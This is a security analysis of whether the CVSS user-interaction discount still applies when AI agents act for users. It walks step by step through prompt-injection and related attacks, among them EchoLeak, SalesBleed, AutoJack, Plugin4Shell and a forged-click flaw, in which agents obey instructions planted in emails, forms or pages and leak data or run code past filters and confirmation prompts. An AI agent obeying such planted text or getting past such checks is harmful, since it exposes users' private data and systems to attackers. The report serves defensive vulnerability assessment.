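# Does requiring a user click still reduce risk once AI agents act autonomously?

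## Why a required click lowers a vulnerability's severity score

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never permitted, such as reading private files or running commands on the machine. Organisations learn of far more vulnerabilities than they can repair. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the public list of vulnerabilities, added 25,068 entries in 2022. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies whose median repair rate was 15.5% of open flaws a month. Organisations therefore have to decide which flaws to repair first, and they usually start with a severity score.

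The best-known severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns and maintains it. To score a flaw, an analyst records several facts about it, including whether the attack needs someone other than the attacker to do something, such as open a link or accept a warning. Needing such a step lowers the score.

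AI agents make it harder to apply the rule that a required click lowers a vulnerability's severity score. An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. An agent that reads a mailbox or browses the web routinely opens messages and follows links. A step that once required a person may then happen with no person present, or with a person who sees only an approval prompt. Whether the lower score still makes sense depends on why analysts gave it.

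### Severity and risk

A flaw's severity depends on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what a particular organisation stands to lose. The CVSS Base Score measures severity, not risk, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023).

The Base score is the CVSS score that nearly everyone sees. The vendor of the vulnerable product usually publishes it, or a third party does, such as the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST. In setting it, the analyst assumes a reasonable worst case, in which the attacker already knows about the flaw and the target's general set-up. Threat metrics can then adjust the score for whether anyone has a working exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Environmental metrics can adjust it for one organisation's own deployment.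 One of these, Modified User Interaction, lets the organisation replace the published value for the click with its own.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* urges organisations to make both adjustments. An unadjusted version 4.0 score is calculated as if a working exploit exists, although only three to five per cent of catalogued flaws have a known one. But as Jacobs and colleagues point out, NIST distributes only the Base metrics at scale, so the vendor's or the database's first judgement about the click tends to remain unchanged. The score also affects compliance, because the payment card industry wrote CVSS into its security standard in 2007, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*. Merchants who handle cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability at or above a set score.

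A separate tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates likelihood. Developed by a working group at FIRST, it applies machine learning to records of past attacks to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes how defenders often take severity from CVSS and likelihood from EPSS. A required click lowers the CVSS score by rule, while in EPSS it is one input whose influence the model learns from data.

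### What counts as user interaction

According to Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0*, version 2 of CVSS counted the victim's part in an attack as part of the attack's complexity. Version 3 made it a separate metric, User Interaction (UI), for which the analyst decides whether the attacker can exploit the vulnerability at will or whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" must take part. FIRST's specification of version 3.1 allows two answers, while its specification of version 4.0, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), allows three.

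| Version | UI value | Meaning | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | None | The attack works without any user's help | An attacker sends harmful traffic to a server that listens on the internet |
| 3.1 | Required | A user must take some action before the attack can work | An administrator installs an application |
| 4.0 | None | No human other than the attacker takes part | An attacker sends packets to the target system |
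| 4.0 | Passive | The user takes a limited, involuntary part and overrides no protection | A person uses a website whose pages the attacker has altered |
| 4.0 | Active | The user does something specific and conscious, or overrides a protection | A person imports a file into a program in a particular way |

Accepting a prompt also counts as Active, the User Interaction value that lowers a score the most. FIRST's examples include a user who accepts or dismisses prompts or security warnings before taking an action, such as opening a file or connecting a device. The confirmation prompts that AI agents show before they act closely resemble this example.

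A required click can count as either of the two newer values, Passive or Active. An attack through a document is typically Passive, according to FIRST's guide for consumers, because the victim only opens the document. The interaction becomes Active if the victim must also enable macros (small programs inside the document), an example from *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a commentary on the draft of version 4.0 by the device-security company Finite State. Following a link is Passive if the victim only views a page, but Active if the victim submits something to it.

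Scorers can disagree even over the older choice between None and Required. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/01/2026* (2026) compares scores from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, with NVD's own. For one flaw, the two agreed on seven of the eight metrics but differed on UI. Wordfence entered None, while NVD entered Required because it had identified browsing, link clicking or some handling of a file.

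Version 4.0 defines None by the absence of "any human user", but the general description of the metric in both versions also includes a user-initiated process. An AI agent that somebody started an hour ago is a user-initiated process but not a human user, so it is unclear from the definitions which phrase applies.

### What the click is worth in points

Version 3.1 turns the analyst's answers into numbers and multiplies them. Four metrics describe how easy the attack is:

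Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (Attack Vector) is how close the attacker must get, AC (Attack Complexity) covers conditions the attacker cannot control, and PR (Privileges Required) is the access the attacker must already have. FIRST sets UI (User Interaction) at 0.85 for None and 0.62 for Required. Since 0.62 divided by 0.85 is about 0.73, a required click lowers the exploitability score by about 27%, whatever the other three values are.

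The Base score adds exploitability to impact, which is calculated from the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A High loss counts as 0.56 in each case. For a flaw with a High loss on all three, 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ is 0.915, and multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.87. Suppose an attacker can reach this flaw over the internet, and the attack is simple and needs no account on the target. The score then depends only on whether somebody has to click.

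| | UI: None | UI: Required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Base score, rounded up | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Rating | Critical | High |

The required click lowers the score by a full point and moves the flaw from Critical, which begins at 9.0, to High. *KEVology*, Beardsley's paper for the security company runZero, reviews the last twelve flaws added in 2025 to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Two of them, one in WatchGuard's Firebox firewall and one in Apple's WebKit browser engine, have the same metrics except for user interaction (UI). The firewall flaw needs no user action and rates Critical, while the browser flaw needs it and rates High. CISA gave federal agencies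 seven days to fix the firewall flaw and twenty-one to fix the browser flaw. The click may not explain that difference, because an ASUS flaw with the same metrics as WatchGuard's also got twenty-one days.

Requiring a click cuts the exploitability part of the score by 27%, but that part contributes at most 3.89 points, so the total can fall by only a little over one point. Whether the rating changes depends on the starting score. Version 3.1 uses a steeper formula when the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and a full-impact flaw of this kind falls only from 10.0 to 9.6, which is still Critical. A full-impact flaw that an attacker can reach only on the local machine falls from 8.4 to 7.8 and stays High. The flaw over which Wordfence and NVD disagreed causes low losses of confidentiality and integrity, and its damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If it doesn't affect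 availability, their two readings give scores of 7.2 (High) and 6.1 (Medium).

The severity formula assigns a required click the value 0.62. It assigns the same value to an attacker who must be on the same local network, and to one who needs an ordinary user account when the damage stays within the vulnerable component. The formula therefore treats persuading a stranger to click as exactly as hard as meeting either of those conditions. FIRST explains that its working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups and then, with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche, tuned the formula until it reproduced the groups, accepting errors of up to half a point. The value for a click was not derived from counts of how often people click. A required click lowers the score by about one point, which is not much larger than the error the group accepted.

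Version 4.0 abandons the multiplication. FIRST gathered some 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to rank them. A flaw now gets its score from the place of its set in that ranking, with small adjustments inside the set. Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction form one group with three levels:

- The top level admits only flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, without privileges and without anybody's interaction.
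- Flaws in the middle level have at least one of those three properties but lack at least one other, and do not require physical access.
- The bottom level holds flaws that have none of the three, together with every flaw that requires physical access.

Any user interaction, Passive or Active, therefore moves a remote flaw out of the top level. In the full-impact example, with no damage beyond the vulnerable system, the score is 9.3 without interaction, 8.7 with Passive interaction and 8.6 with Active interaction. Passive interaction ranks equal to an attack from an adjacent network, which FIRST's consumer guide scores at 8.7, and Active interaction ranks one small step lower. Nearly all of the reduction comes from requiring a person's involvement. The score differs by only 0.1 between a person who happened to visit an altered web page and one who knowingly overrode a warning.

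### The case for the discount

FIRST gives a reason for the way it scores the Attack Vector: more people can attack a system over a network than can get their hands on the device. Its definition of User Interaction comes with no such explanation. But the definition and the way practitioners talk about clicks suggest four premises:

1. The attacker cannot perform the step.
2. Some targets will not perform it.
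3. A person may notice something wrong and stop.
4. People act one at a time, which limits the scale of an attack.

The claim about control is closest to the official text, which bases the score on whether an attack can proceed solely at the attacker's will. Beardsley, who used to run the CISA catalogue, illustrates it with a flaw in the Chromium browser. The attacker has to lure somebody to a malicious site, or plant a malicious advertisement on a site the victim likes, and then wait. Such attacks "cannot be launched at will by attackers targeting specific victims". Even if every victim eventually clicked, the attacker could not choose when, and a defender might fix the flaw in the meantime.

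How much a required click reduces an attacker's chance of success depends on whom the attacker needs to reach. Suppose one recipient in twenty opens a malicious link. An attacker who must reach one particular person succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who can use anyone in a company can write to a hundred employees, and if they decide independently, the chance that at least one opens the link is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The reluctance of individuals therefore protects a journalist or a finance director far better than it protects a large organisation with one shared network. CVSS lowers the score by the same amount in both cases, which is defensible because the score describes only the flaw.

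The distinction between Passive and Active interactions rests on the hope that a person will notice something. Debricked describes Passive interactions as those a user cannot reasonably recognise as part of an attack, and Active ones as those an educated user can spot. Finite State concludes that training and timely warnings can reduce Active interactions, whereas even a savvy user cannot avoid an exploit that runs at login. On this reading, vigilance can justify a lower score only for Active flaws. Yet in the example above, Active lowers the score by just a tenth of a point more than Passive does, so the experts who ranked the combinations either put little faith in vigilance or thought the other reasons mattered more. Doubts about vigilance would be understandable, since people who see many warnings tend to read them less carefully. The same decline in attention to an agent's confirmation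 prompts, known as approval fatigue, is an obvious worry.

Version 4.0 has a separate metric for scale, called Automatable, which records whether an attacker can reliably automate four stages of an attack across many targets: finding them, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. The standard example of an automatable attack is a worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself. An attack that needs a click can automate the first three stages but then has to wait for each person to click. FIRST classes Automatable as a supplemental metric, so it never changes the score. Scale affects the score only through User Interaction, if at all.

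The four premises can fail separately. Software that opened every message on arrival would eliminate refusals and most of the delay. It might be good or bad at spotting a trick, and someone other than the attacker would still be opening the message.

### Whether the value predicts real attacks

If a required click hinders attackers, flaws that need one should make up a smaller share of real attacks than of known flaws. The available studies mostly test the CVSS score as a whole. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared public vulnerability databases with attacks recorded by the security company Symantec. The score helped to predict attacks only for flaws that criminals had bundled into exploit kits, ready-made attack software sold on the black market. The study used CVSS version 2, which had no user interaction (UI) metric.

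Jacobs and colleagues ran a larger test when they built the third version of EPSS. Their data covered 192,035 published vulnerabilities and 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation between July 2016 and December 2022. Attackers had targeted 6.4% of the vulnerabilities. The researchers used the state of each vulnerability on 1 December 2022 to predict attacks over the following 30 days, and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of vulnerabilities under attack, which was about 0.04 that month. EPSS got 0.779, while the CVSS Base score got 0.051, barely better than chance. Repairing every vulnerability with a Base score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of those attacked, but would have meant repairing 58.1% of all vulnerabilities. Using EPSS to choose which to repair would have given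 the same coverage with 7.3%.

That weakens the case for using the Base score as a forecast, but it is little evidence about the click, since one metric can be predictive even when the overall score isn't. User Interaction is one of the 1,477 inputs to the EPSS model. Jacobs and colleagues also compared six simple rules for choosing repairs, one of which used a single CVSS metric, Privileges Required. Flaws that need no privileges made up 70% of all flaws and 88.1% of those under attack, so attackers favoured them, though not dramatically. None of the six rules used User Interaction. The same calculation for User Interaction would settle the matter, but it is missing from this evidence.

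Of the twelve flaws from the CISA catalogue that Beardsley tabulates, three need a user to act and nine do not. This is only weak evidence that attackers prefer flaws that need no click. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (2021) found that most published flaws need very little user interaction, so the same split could appear even if attackers were indifferent to the click. The three cases do show that attackers exploit flaws that need a user to act in real attacks. Beardsley also counts 483 of the 1,488 flaws in the whole catalogue (32%) as giving an attacker immediate entry from outside. To be counted, a flaw must allow a network attack, require no privileges or user interaction, and have a high impact on integrity. The other thousand or so flaws each failed at least one of these four criteria, but the total does not show how many failed because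 they need a click.

Another of Beardsley's tables looks more favourable to the discount. In January 2026, the ten flaws in the catalogue with the lowest EPSS predictions were all in Apple products, and nine were in WebKit, where an attack usually needs the victim to load a page. EPSS gave each less than a 0.1% chance of exploitation in the next month, although attackers had already exploited all ten. Beardsley attributes the low predictions to attackers using such flaws against a few chosen people, often journalists and activists, and to iPhone updates reaching most users quickly.

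Low EPSS predictions for browser flaws may also reflect gaps in the data. The sensors that supply EPSS with its record of attacks sit mostly at the public edge of company networks, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that these sensors detect attacks over the network better than attacks on an individual machine. The sensors also detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature. An exploit that runs once, in one person's browser, after that person opens a link, may never enter the data. A model trained on those data would then underestimate how common click-dependent attacks are. Because this bias favours the one-point reduction, the low predictions are weak support for it. The reduction rests on experienced people's judgement about the four premises, which were about human victims.

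### Agents and the attacks that reach them

An agent works in a loop. Software gives a language model the user's goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a mail search. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another action or reports that it has finished. Some agents show the user a confirmation prompt before certain actions. Many also have some form of auto-approval, which lets actions proceed without a prompt each time.

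The model receives both the user's request and the contents of a fetched web page as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the page. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts on them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent through its own interface and needs no access to the user's account.

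Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message is from an attacker and contains instructions for the agent. The agent has to open the message to summarise it. If it then follows the instructions, it may search the mailbox for confidential documents and send what it finds to the attacker. After the attacker sends the email, the agent carries out every step of the attack, including opening the message, while the user only makes an ordinary request.

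A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim acting on the attacker's content. A one-click attack needs one act by the victim, usually opening a link. Before AI agents existed, security researchers already used "zero-click" for attacks that take over a phone when a message arrives. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, brought the term into wide use for AI assistants.

These labels do not exactly match the CVSS values. In the email example, the attack counts as zero-click because the victim never interacted with the attacker's message. But the agent read the message only because the victim asked for the summary. Version 4.0 has a value, Passive, for people who unwittingly trigger an attack during normal use. An analyst can therefore have reason to take half a point off the score of an attack that researchers call zero-click.

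## Published attacks in which nobody clicked

The first premise behind the lower score is that an attacker cannot perform the step left to the victim. Since June 2025, researchers have published attacks on AI agents in which software performs that step. Four of these attacks, EchoLeak, SalesBleed, AutoJack and Plugin4Shell, differ in how much a person still had to do before the software acted.

### EchoLeak: an email the recipient never opened

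Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and chats for relevant material, then passes the question and what it finds to a language model. Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, describes this design in a write-up published by Cato Networks (2025). Because Copilot searches the mailbox, anyone can put text where it will search by sending the user an email.

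Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and found the flaw in January 2025. The table compares their attack with an ordinary phishing email that tricks its recipient into running a harmful program.

| Step | Ordinary phishing email | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the email | Attacker | Attacker |
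| 2. Ask a question about work | No such step | User |
| 3. Open the email | Recipient | Copilot |
| 4. Do what the email asks | Recipient | Copilot |
| 5. Collect confidential material | Attacker's program | Copilot |
| 6. Send it to the attacker | Attacker's program | User's browser, by loading an image |

Copilot performed steps 3 and 4, which the recipient performs in a phishing attack. In earlier attacks, step 6 had often needed a person too. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) places EchoLeak in a family of attacks already seen in about a dozen products. In those attacks, the assistant puts stolen data into the address of a link, and the data reach the attacker when somebody clicks it. Aim's researchers first got Copilot to produce such a link, then an image, which a browser loads without a click. The attack got past all of Microsoft's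 filters against injected instructions, outside links and outside images.

The attack could expose anything in the model's context, meaning the text it reads before answering. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a customer FAQ, lists the entire chat history and the material Copilot had fetched from the organisation's systems. Copilot's default settings very likely left an organisation at risk, although an administrator could have configured it to ignore external email.

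Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Customers did not have to install anything. In its statement, Microsoft said only that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence.

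Gruss thinks a lasting fix requires a redesign, because agents process trusted and untrusted text together. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study of the attack, recommends several such changes, including separating the two kinds of text in the prompt and making access to data depend on where a piece of text came from.

### What the user still had to do

Goldman writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which would let an attack begin on delivery. Abdullahi (2025), in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, writes that users need not take any action. Both descriptions go further than Aim's account of the mechanism. Copilot retrieves material in response to a question, and the model reads an email only if a question brings it up. Willison includes this step, writing that the researchers prepared the email so that an innocuous question would probably retrieve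 it. Aim, quoted by Abdullahi, is more careful than the headlines and claims that the attack does not rely on "any specific victim behavior".

People who never used Copilot were therefore safe from EchoLeak, but each question a user asked it gave the attacker another chance.

EchoLeak fits the definition of a zero-click attack even though the user has to start a task, for example by asking Copilot about parental leave. The user has not chosen the attacker's email, has probably not seen it, and has no opportunity to find it suspicious. Gruss's comparison with zero-click attacks on mobile phones is looser, because a phone can process a hostile message as soon as it arrives, while the EchoLeak attacker had to wait for the user to ask a question.

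Premise 1 therefore fails only in part. The attacker no longer needs a person to open the message but still cannot choose when the assistant retrieves it. This delay gives less protection the more often people use the assistant. Suppose one question in twenty retrieves the email and a user asks ten questions a day. If each question is an independent chance, the probability that at least one retrieves it within five working days is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A phishing email that one recipient in twenty opens would have a 5% chance of succeeding against the same user. The comparison slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, since real questions cluster around a few topics and some users would never ask about the right one. But Copilot searches the mailbox again for every question, while a person who distrusts an email can delete it.

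Other researchers use "zero-click" for attacks that begin with routine use. Zenity, an agent-security company, applies the term "0click" to a 2024 demonstration in which its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, showed how everyday use of Copilot could lead to a compromise. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes another of Bargury's demonstrations, against Salesforce's assistant Einstein. The attacker plants records in a customer database and waits for a sales representative to ask for the latest cases. Zenity also dates leaking data through an image to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used the technique against a Bing agent. The common description of EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on an AI agent is therefore open to dispute.

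### What the missing click was worth

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, which is Critical. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the company's choices as a vector, the standard shorthand for a CVSS assessment. In Microsoft's assessment, the attack works over a network, is not complex, and needs neither privileges nor user interaction. The damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Confidentiality suffers a High loss, integrity a Low one and availability none. A Low loss counts as 0.22, so the combined loss (ISS) is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22), or 0.657. For damage that spreads, version 3.1 then calculates:

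Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), rounded up

Changing only the value for user interaction gives the following results.

| | UI: None | UI: Required |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Sum × 1.08 | 9.29 | 8.16 |
| Base score | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Rating | Critical | High |

The two columns roughly match two stages of Aim's research. If Copilot could have produced only a link, somebody would have had to click it, and the same damage would have scored 8.2. The score was 1.1 points higher because the image required no click.

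NVD also scored the flaw and agreed with Microsoft that it needs no user interaction. But NVD judged that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component and did not affect integrity, which gives a score of 7.5. That is 1.8 points below Microsoft's score, a larger difference than requiring a click would make. With UI Required, NVD's score would fall to 6.5, which is Medium.

Neither Microsoft nor NVD counted the user's question as interaction, though the case for counting it would be stronger under CVSS 4.0, which has a Passive value. Microsoft also rated the attack's complexity as Low, meaning an attacker can expect to repeat it successfully, even though the email had to pass several filters. CISA's assessment in the same entry marks the attack as automatable. This supports the fourth premise, about scale, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and each recipient's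 assistant can carry out the remaining steps.

### SalesBleed: the same attack through a web form

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep their records of customers and deals, and Agentforce is its platform for agents that work with those records. On 24 September 2026, Zenity's researchers published a set of flaws in Agentforce that they named SalesBleed. The attacker never had to log in to the victim's Salesforce system, as Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, gives the sequence:

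1. The attacker fills in a company's public enquiry form.
2. Salesforce stores the enquiry as a lead, the record of a possible customer.
3. An employee asks Agentforce to process the new lead.
4. The agent reads the record, treats part of its text as instructions, and looks up other records that the employee has permission to see.
5. The agent includes the data in the address of an image in its reply.
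6. The employee's browser loads the image and so sends the data to the attacker's server.

In the past, a salesperson would have read the enquiry and decided what to do. Here the employee delegates the reading to the agent, as the agent is designed to allow, and may never see the hostile text. As with EchoLeak, the employee starts a task and the agent acts on the attacker's content. The employee's request is more directly related to that content than a Copilot user's question is, because it concerns the record the attacker submitted.

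A second version used the workplace messaging service Slack, which fetches any link in a message to build a preview. The agent posted the link and Slack fetched it, so nobody had to click. In a third version, the agent posted phishing messages to colleagues in Slack without needing anyone's confirmation, and the messages did not clearly show who had prompted them. The colleagues would still have had to fall for the messages, so the agent mainly made the attacker look like an insider.

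The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but the attacker could have asked for anything within the agent's reach. The record containing the attacker's instructions also stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger them. In some cases Agentforce showed the employee a message that it had blocked the content for security reasons, although the data had already left. Antipov compares this with a flaw researchers found the same month in Kiro, a coding tool, where data could reach an attacker before the user pressed the button granting permission.

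Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Poireault reports that Salesforce made the main repair on 18 August, fixing the control that restricts which outside addresses an agent's output may contact. Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed this repair a day later. Salesforce finished the Slack repairs on 21 September. Agentforce now identifies the sender of such messages. Salesforce also restored a human step to address one of the flaws, so by default Agentforce asks the user to confirm risky actions in Slack.

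Salesforce had fixed a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, a year earlier. It used the same enquiry form and had a CVSS score of 9.4, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that the fix stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Agents still obeyed text in a lead, however, and SalesBleed used another route to get data out. SalesBleed has no CVE number, the identifier public databases use for a flaw, as 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. A security team that sorts its work by published scores would therefore not have come across it.

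### AutoJack: a page the agent opens

In AutoJack, which Microsoft (2026) published in June, the agent loads a hostile web page and the attacker ends up running programs on the developer's computer. AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for building agents, and AutoGen Studio is a prototype interface in which developers try them out. A development version of the Studio included a local service that could start programs. Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages, ran it on the same computer, and demonstrated these steps:

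1. A user gives the agent the address of the attacker's page and asks for a summary.
2. The agent opens the page in its own browser.
3. Code in the page connects to the Studio's local service.
4. The service starts a program of the attacker's choice with the developer's access rights.

In the demonstration the program was a calculator, which appeared within seconds.

Before agents, a person would have opened the page, and the attack would have failed because the local service refused connections from outside pages in an ordinary browser. Microsoft calls this the right control for a human user. The agent's browser made the attack possible because the service trusted software running on the same computer.

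How the model interprets the text matters less here than in EchoLeak, because the page's code runs regardless once the agent has loaded it. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions may flag content that steers an agent towards a hostile page, but it does not intercept the code that runs afterwards. Even an agent that followed no injected instructions would have been vulnerable if its user asked for a summary of that page.

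AutoJack is harder to classify as a zero-click attack. Microsoft writes that it needs no user interaction "beyond getting the agent to render the attacker's page", but in the recorded demonstration a user does that by submitting the attacker's address. This is nearly the same as clicking a link, so the demonstration is a one-click attack under this report's definitions. Microsoft also describes ways for the agent to reach the page when the user only starts a task, such as through hostile text in something the agent read earlier.

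Microsoft's account classifies the underlying weaknesses by type but gives no CVSS score. Assuming a High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, all within the vulnerable component, the score would be 9.8 if the agent can reach the page by itself and 8.8 if a user must supply the address, as in the previous section's worked example.

The maintainers changed the service so that a connecting page can no longer specify which program to start, and they applied the Studio's normal login checks to it. The flawed code never reached the published package, so it affected only developers who built the Studio from source while the flaw was present. For agents in general, Microsoft advises developers to require authentication even from programs on the same machine, and to run an agent's browser under a different identity from their own.

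### Plugin4Shell: an update nobody approves

In September 2026, the security firm AIR reported a flaw in how coding agents install plugins. Exploiting it requires neither a question nor an address. Coding agents write and run software on a programmer's computer, and plugins from online marketplaces give them extra tools. A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the exact version its reviewers approved, which is meant to stop the author from changing it after review. The agent should then install only that version. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI never verified that they had received the approved version.

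The attack begins after an employee has installed a reviewed, harmless plugin. The attacker takes over the repository that holds the plugin's code and replaces it with a malicious version. The agent fetches the malicious version and treats it as the approved one. The new code runs with the employee's access to files, internal systems and data.

AIR Security writes that the attack requires no user interaction of any kind. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, writes that it needs no click when automatic updates are on. When they are off, somebody presumably has to install or update the plugin. FIRST's example of required interaction in CVSS version 3.1 is an administrator installing an application, so the correct User Interaction value for this flaw may depend on whether automatic updates are on.

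Plugin4Shell is weaker evidence about agents than the "zero-click" label suggests. The attack works through the updater, without any decision by the language model, and programs were updating themselves long before AI agents existed. The agent mainly increases how much the attacker can reach, because a plugin inherits the broad permissions that the employee has given the agent.

The attacker must also control a repository first. AIR Security considers this a low barrier, citing its earlier research, which reported the takeover of 925 skills (a related kind of add-on) affecting 134,000 agents. The firm has a commercial interest because it offers its own marketplace and filter. It says customers using them were unaffected.

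AIR Security rates the flaw as high severity. A marketplace cannot fully repair it, because the faulty check runs inside the agent. Sakis reported on 21 September that Claude Code was safe starting with version 2.1.179 and Codex starting with version 0.146.0, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same version numbers in October. When Sakis wrote, GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

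### When software supplies the click

Manifold Security, another security firm, found a case in July 2026 that contradicts premise 1 more literally. Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser, waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks. It did not check that the click came from a person, so another browser extension could forge one and make the agent read the user's email, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high under default settings and critical when the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode. The victim must already have installed the hostile extension, which is a considerable condition, but once it was installed, requiring a click gave no protection.

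Companies run some coding agents in automated workflows where nobody is available to answer a confirmation prompt. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers attacks on such workflows that researchers presented in August 2026. Google rated the flaw in its own agent, Gemini CLI, at 10.0 and changed which content the agent trusts in non-interactive settings. In CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that needs user interaction can score at most 9.6, so a 10.0 on that scale implies UI None. That value is hard to dispute for an unattended agent, because no user is there to ask a question that might count as interaction.

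### Demonstrations and attacks in use

All four main cases became public as researchers' findings. A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with EchoLeak before it affected any customers. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. CISA recorded no exploitation on 14 June 2025, but that was three days after publication. On 16 November 2026, EPSS estimated a 7.2% chance that somebody would try to exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of catalogued flaws. That estimate is not good evidence of real attacks, because Microsoft had repaired the flaw 17 months earlier and the network sensors behind EPSS are badly placed to detect an email that takes effect inside Copilot.

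三村 found no confirmed abuse of SalesBleed in public material. Microsoft describes AutoJack as a controlled proof of concept on a single workstation. AIR Security says that in earlier work outside the laboratory, its researchers built a malicious skill, watched it spread, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. That experiment tested how readily people install add-ons, not the flaw in pinning.

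A working demonstration is enough for a Base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case. It shows that an attack can succeed without a click, but not how often agents follow hostile instructions in ordinary use or how many criminals have tried. These cases therefore support scoring the severity of such flaws without the reduction for a click, but they are much weaker evidence that attacks on agents are already common.

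Willison attributes data theft through agents to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Zenity's researchers found much the same three conditions in Agentforce. EchoLeak and SalesBleed fit the trifecta exactly. AutoJack and Plugin4Shell fit it more loosely, because an attacker who can run programs on a computer can usually use its internet connection to send data out.

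| Case | What a person still did | Untrusted content | Access | Route out | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | Email | Mail, files and chats | Image that the browser loads | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) |
| SalesBleed | Asked the agent to process a lead | Web form entry | Customer and sales records | Image, or Slack link preview | No CVE entry |
| AutoJack | Supplied the address in the demonstration | Web page | Local service that starts programs | The computer's own connection | No CVSS score in Microsoft's report |
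| Plugin4Shell | Installed the plugin earlier, with automatic updates on | Substituted plugin code | Everything the employee can reach | The computer's own connection | High (AIR Security) |

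## Published attacks that still need one click

Some published attacks on agents still need a person to open a link, a web page or a file, unlike EchoLeak, which worked even if the recipient never opened the attacker's email. The attacker has to persuade someone to act and then wait for them to do it. In 2026, researchers described such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the personal assistant OpenClaw and ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents. Each attack required only a small action from the user, but the results ranged from a script running in a browser to an agent that carried out an attacker's commands day and night.

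### SearchLeak: a link to a genuine Microsoft address

Copilot has a search page where employees can look for emails, meetings and files by describing them in ordinary language. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published by a data-security company, describes an attack through that page:

1. The attacker sends an employee a link by email or chat.
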